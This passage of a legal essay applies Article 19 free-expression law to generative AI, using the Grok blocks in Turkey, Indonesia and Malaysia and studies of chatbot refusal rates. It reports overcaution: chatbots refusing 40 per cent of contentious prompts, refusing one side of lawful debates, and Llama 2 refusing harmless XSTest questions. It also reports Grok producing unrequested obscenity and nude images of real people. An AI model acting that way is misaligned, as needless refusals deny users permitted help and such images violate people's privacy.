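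Users could also get round the blocks with a VPN, a common tool that makes a person appear to be in another country, according to eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban*. Someone determined to make an abusive picture has more reason to do this than the chemistry student does, so the blocks may have stopped more harmless use than harmful use. They gave victims little direct protection. They make more sense as pressure on the company, and X did promise safeguards within weeks. Such pressure is proportionate only while the company refuses to act, and both governments lifted their blocks once X had agreed to do so.

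| | Turkey, July 2025 | Indonesia, January 2026 | Malaysia, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the State blocked | 50 posts | The service, for 22 days | The service, for 12 days |
| Who decided | A judge | A ministry | A regulator |
| Legality | Fails in practice, because judges ignore the law's main limit | Passes for sexual images of real people | Passes for sexual images of real people |
| Legitimate aim | Not shown | Privacy and children's rights | Privacy and children's rights |
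| Necessity | Fails, since insult alone is not enough | Doubtful, because the ministry could have ordered a narrower measure first | Defensible as a short emergency measure, after two notices |

Turkey's order was the narrowest and a judge signed it, but it is the hardest to justify. Kaye wanted independent courts to decide on removals because he expected them to examine the reasons for a restriction. A court that uses standard wording to approve requests does not provide that safeguard. İFÖD found such wording in almost all the decisions it examined from 2025.

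### The user's own expression

All of this assumes that the orders restricted somebody's freedom of expression. Article 19(2) grants that freedom to "everyone". According to the Human Rights Committee's General Comment 31, from 2004, the beneficiaries of the Covenant's rights are individuals, although they may enjoy some rights together with others. A chatbot's answer might therefore be protected through the rights of the person who asked for it, the people who read it or the people behind the company. It might also be protected as the machine's own expression, if a machine can hold the right.

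The user has a good claim to protection when the output expresses what the user wanted to say. Suppose a man in Izmir tags Grok and asks for four rude lines about the president in the style of a folk song. He chose the subject, target and tone, and chose to have the result appear in public. If a court blocks the verse, it restricts his freedom to impart ideas, just as it would if he had paid a songwriter to write it. Now suppose his neighbour asks what year the president took office, and the reply gives the year and adds an obscenity. The obscenity is not her expression, because she neither asked for it nor expected it.

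The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers criteria for telling such cases apart. A steering committee of the Council of Europe, the 46-member organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, adopted it in December 2025. The note acknowledges that lawyers still debate whether AI-assisted expression deserves the same protection as other human expression, and that the European Court of Human Rights has not yet ruled on generative AI. It suggests considering:

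1. whether a person directed the output, or the system produced it partly or wholly by itself;
2. how the developers designed the system at each stage, and why;
3. the substance of the human expression in the output, which may come from the user's request or from earlier works in the training data;
4. how closely the output follows what the user intended.

The first and fourth criteria distinguish the song from the obscenity. The second is less helpful. If a developer trained its model to be vulgar, that bears on the developer's responsibility, but the man in Izmir wanted vulgarity and the verse is no less his. The third raises a difficulty that the Council of Europe does not resolve, because millions of people wrote the text a model learned from and few of them would recognise an answer as their own.

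The criteria can also support treating unpleasant output as the user's expression. A man who gives Grok a photograph of a colleague and asks for a nude version has closely directed the result, and the picture matches his intention, so it may well be his expression. A State may still ban it, because the colleague's privacy is an interest listed in Article 19 and no milder measure would protect it as well.

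### What other people may read

The neighbour's answer is easier to protect under the second reading, which treats generated output as information that people have a right to seek and receive. She was seeking a date, and everyone else who might have read the reply on X was a potential recipient. The Turkish order blocked access for all of them. This reading fits the posts about the deputy minister's shares especially well. Stockholm Center for Freedom quotes the media scholar Ceren Sözeri, who objects to such blocks because the public needs this information to hold officials to account, an argument that applies whether a journalist or a program wrote the summary.

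Article 19(2) does not require information to have a human author, and the 2025 Joint Declaration is consistent with this reading. A lawyer for the Turkish government might answer that a right to receive information depends on someone who wants to impart it. The European Court took roughly that approach in *Leander v. Sweden* in 1987, when it described the right as protection against a government that stops people receiving what others are willing to tell them. A model is neither willing nor unwilling, but xAI offers the service to the public and wants people to read the answers. There is therefore a willing supplier even if no one composed the particular sentence, much as there is when a library lends an anonymous medieval chronicle.

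The breadth of this reading is also a fair concern, because satellite navigation and blood pressure monitors produce information too. A government should not have to defend every rule about them as if it were closing a newspaper, and most such rules would pass the test quickly. A law requiring a medical chatbot to give accurate doses serves public health and leaves people better informed. The test becomes demanding when a government restricts a chatbot because it dislikes the answers about itself, since people most need the protection then.

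The right to receive information is a right against the State, so a Turkish reader could use it to challenge the court's order but not to make xAI answer her questions.

### Why the company's claim is weaker under the Covenant

A company might prefer to argue that the output is its own speech. xAI, for example, wrote the instructions that set Grok's tone and decided when to loosen the filters.

The company's first problem under the Covenant is that companies do not hold the rights, and the Human Rights Committee accepts complaints only from individuals (General Comment 31). People in business can still complain as individuals. In *Singer v. Canada* (1994), a shopkeeper in Quebec challenged a law that restricted advertising in English. Canada argued that the rights at stake belonged to his company, but the Committee disagreed because the law had affected him personally and his freedom of expression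 was his own. An xAI engineer who wrote Grok's instructions could try the same argument if a government ordered her to rewrite them. She would have difficulty extending it to an insult Grok generated that she had never seen and would not have approved.

xAI's own response to the July incident also makes the argument awkward. Its statement, which Global Voices reproduces, said that it was working to remove "inappropriate posts" and had taken action against hate speech. A company can defend an answer as its message or apologise for it as a malfunction, but it is difficult to do both. If it did adopt the answers as its own speech, it would also find it harder to avoid liability for those that defame someone.

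Companies have more protection under the European Convention, which allows any non-governmental organisation, including a business, to bring a case. The European Court has long accepted that businesses can rely on the right to freedom of expression in Article 10. Turkey is also a party to this Convention, so X or xAI could challenge the Turkish order in Strasbourg in its own name. The Court would still have to decide whether Grok's replies were the company's expression.

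Even in the United States, where corporations have strong free speech rights, the argument that chatbot output is protected speech has had a mixed reception. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 the judge declined to hold, at that early stage, that they were speech, but she accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court decided the question. The ruling is one trial judge's provisional view, but it suggests that users may have a stronger claim than companies, even where companies have free speech rights.

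The claim that the output is the machine's own expression fails because the Committee limits the Covenant's rights to individuals and the Joint Declaration rules out such claims by AI. Global Voices asked Grok for its reaction to the court's decision and published its fluent, first-person reply. A system trained on human writing will produce such a reply whether or not it has any interest in the outcome.

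The second reading is therefore the best general basis for protecting generated output, with the first added when a user has shaped what the system produced. Neither helps someone much in practice if they don't know about the order. According to İFÖD, X generally hides accounts and posts in Turkey without forwarding the court's decision to the people concerned. Even if it did, a notice about a Grok post would naturally go to xAI, which owns the account. The man who asked for the song and the people who would have read it might never learn of the order, although they hold the right and the Covenant entitles them to a remedy.

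### Is a refusal content moderation?

A chatbot can also withhold an answer without any order from a State. The rapporteurs described moderation as something platforms do to users' posts, but when a chatbot declines a request, there is no post to remove. On that description, a refusal is closer to declining to write something for a user than to moderating what the user has said.

The comparison works less well given how refusals arise. Some services run a separate filter that checks the user's request or the model's draft and blocks it if it appears to break a rule. This closely resembles the upload filters that Kaye opposed, since a program checks a person's words and blocks them before anyone else can read the result. In other cases the company has trained the model itself to decline, so there is no separate decision to inspect. Users usually cannot tell which happened.

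The Council of Europe is more direct on this point than any of the UN texts. It accepts in paragraph 26 of its guidance note that filters and guardrails on generative AI "can amount to content moderation", and warns that badly designed ones risk becoming censorship at worst. In paragraph 79 it adds that fine-tuning them can cause "unjustified interference" with freedom of expression. It considers damage particularly likely when the filters are automated, have no human oversight and ignore parody, satire or cultural differences. It refers companies to principles it had already developed for platforms, including transparency, proportionality, independent review and "human rights by default", the phrase Kaye used in 2018.

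The guidance note is not binding and addresses governments more than companies. It warns that too little moderation can spread discrimination and hate speech. It is more useful than OHCHR's list of harms because it identifies the refusal mechanism as a possible interference, so a government or a user can ask whether a particular guardrail is proportionate. It recommends that States set up independent observatories with permanent facilities for testing generative AI, and notes that a considerable gap remains in monitoring undue restrictions on expression.

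### How often chatbots refuse

Researchers have filled part of that gap. In February 2024 The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that argues for strong protection of expression, published *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*. The paper compared the usage policies of six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, with international human rights law, and found their rules on hate speech and misinformation too vague and broad. Google, for example, prohibited content that "promotes or encourages hatred", a much lower threshold than the incitement described in Article 20(2).

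The researchers then gave the chatbots 140 prompts on controversial subjects, none of which asked for abuse of any group. The chatbots refused 40 per cent of them. Every chatbot refused to write a post opposing transgender women's participation in women's sports tournaments, while most were willing to write one supporting it. The researchers deliberately chose contentious prompts, so the overall refusal rate is a poor guide to everyday use. The one-sided refusals matter more, because a tool that will argue only one side of a lawful public debate is treating users differently because of their views.

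These figures are for the chatbots of early 2024. When the group repeated the test in 2025, it found that chatbots answered more often. Its larger report that year, *That Violates My Policies*, examined models from eight developers and the laws of the countries it compared. Repeated tests are useful because a company can change a model's behaviour without changing its published policy.

*XSTest*, a benchmark by Paul Röttger and colleagues (2024), measures a simpler kind of mistake. Its 250 safe questions, such as how to "kill" a computer process, resemble dangerous ones. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard safety instructions, refused 38 per cent of the questions outright, though newer models do much better. Nobody would defend those refusals as a policy choice, so they resemble the nudity filter that deleted the cancer campaign. In the tests on transgender athletes, by contrast, the company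 may have wanted its model to decline, or at least been content that it did.

Some refusals result from government rules. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36 per cent and Baidu's 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models each refused fewer than 3 per cent. Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Developers' own caution may explain part of the difference. To the extent that the rules explain it, the State is restricting what people can find out, and the three-part test should apply as it would to a blocked website. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it, so here too the test is a standard and not a treaty duty.

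A common weakness of counting refusals is that a simple count may record an evasive answer as a reply. A model that answers a question about a massacre with three paragraphs on the city's architecture withholds the same information as one that declines openly, but an open refusal at least lets the user know to look elsewhere.

### Should companies justify refusals under Article 19?

One argument for applying the test to refusals is that people increasingly ask chatbots what they would once have looked up themselves, and a few companies supply most of the answers. If those companies all decline the same subject, millions of people lose an easy way to learn about it. Human rights standards would also give a company something to cite when a ministry asks it to refuse something new, just as they gave Facebook something to cite in Thailand.

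However, the freedom to seek information has never included a right to somebody else's help. A platform that deletes a woman's post removes her own words, but if a chatbot refuses to write her a speech in favour of a flat tax, she can write it herself, ask a competing service or run an open model on her own computer. Companies also refuse requests for many harmless reasons that Article 19(3) does not list. A bank that limits its assistant to questions about accounts is not doing so to protect public order or morals, and it would be absurd to make the bank prove that refusing to discuss poetry is necessary in the sense of the Covenant.

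A company may also object to being made to produce content. Hosting a customer's racist joke is a different kind of involvement from writing one for him, and many people who think a platform should host the joke would not expect a developer to write it. The objection is weaker for information than for advocacy. A developer does not endorse a banned party by explaining what it stands for, just as an encyclopaedia does not endorse the parties it describes.

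These objections show that not every refusal must serve one of the listed aims, but they do not affect the parts of the test about how a company makes and applies its rules. A developer can meet those parts and still refuse to write the racist joke. Developers present general-purpose chatbots as ready to answer nearly anything, so users reasonably expect to know the exceptions. A developer can publish them in precise terms, tell users when a rule caused a refusal, and check that the model treats opposing sides alike. It can also do something milder than refuse, such as answer the factual part of a request or add context.

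The Grok cases show why a refusal needs to be precise. If Grok had declined to undress photographs of real people, Indonesia and Malaysia would have had no reason to block the service, and the chemistry student would have kept her access. That refusal would easily pass the full three-part test. Refusing to draw any woman in a swimming costume would also have satisfied the regulators, but it would have prevented many innocent uses, including work by a fashion designer or a swimming teacher.

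Government pressure can also lead companies to restrict chatbots too much. The Turkish lawyer Faruk Çayır, quoted by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, warns that attempts to stop AI systems from responding on particular subjects could amount to preventive censorship. For example, after several orders to block posts about officials' finances, xAI might have Grok decline all questions on that subject from users in Turkey. There would then be no new posts to block and no decision for anyone to appeal. Khan asked platforms to publish governments' removal demands and their own responses. Companies should do the same for demands to change what a chatbot will answer.
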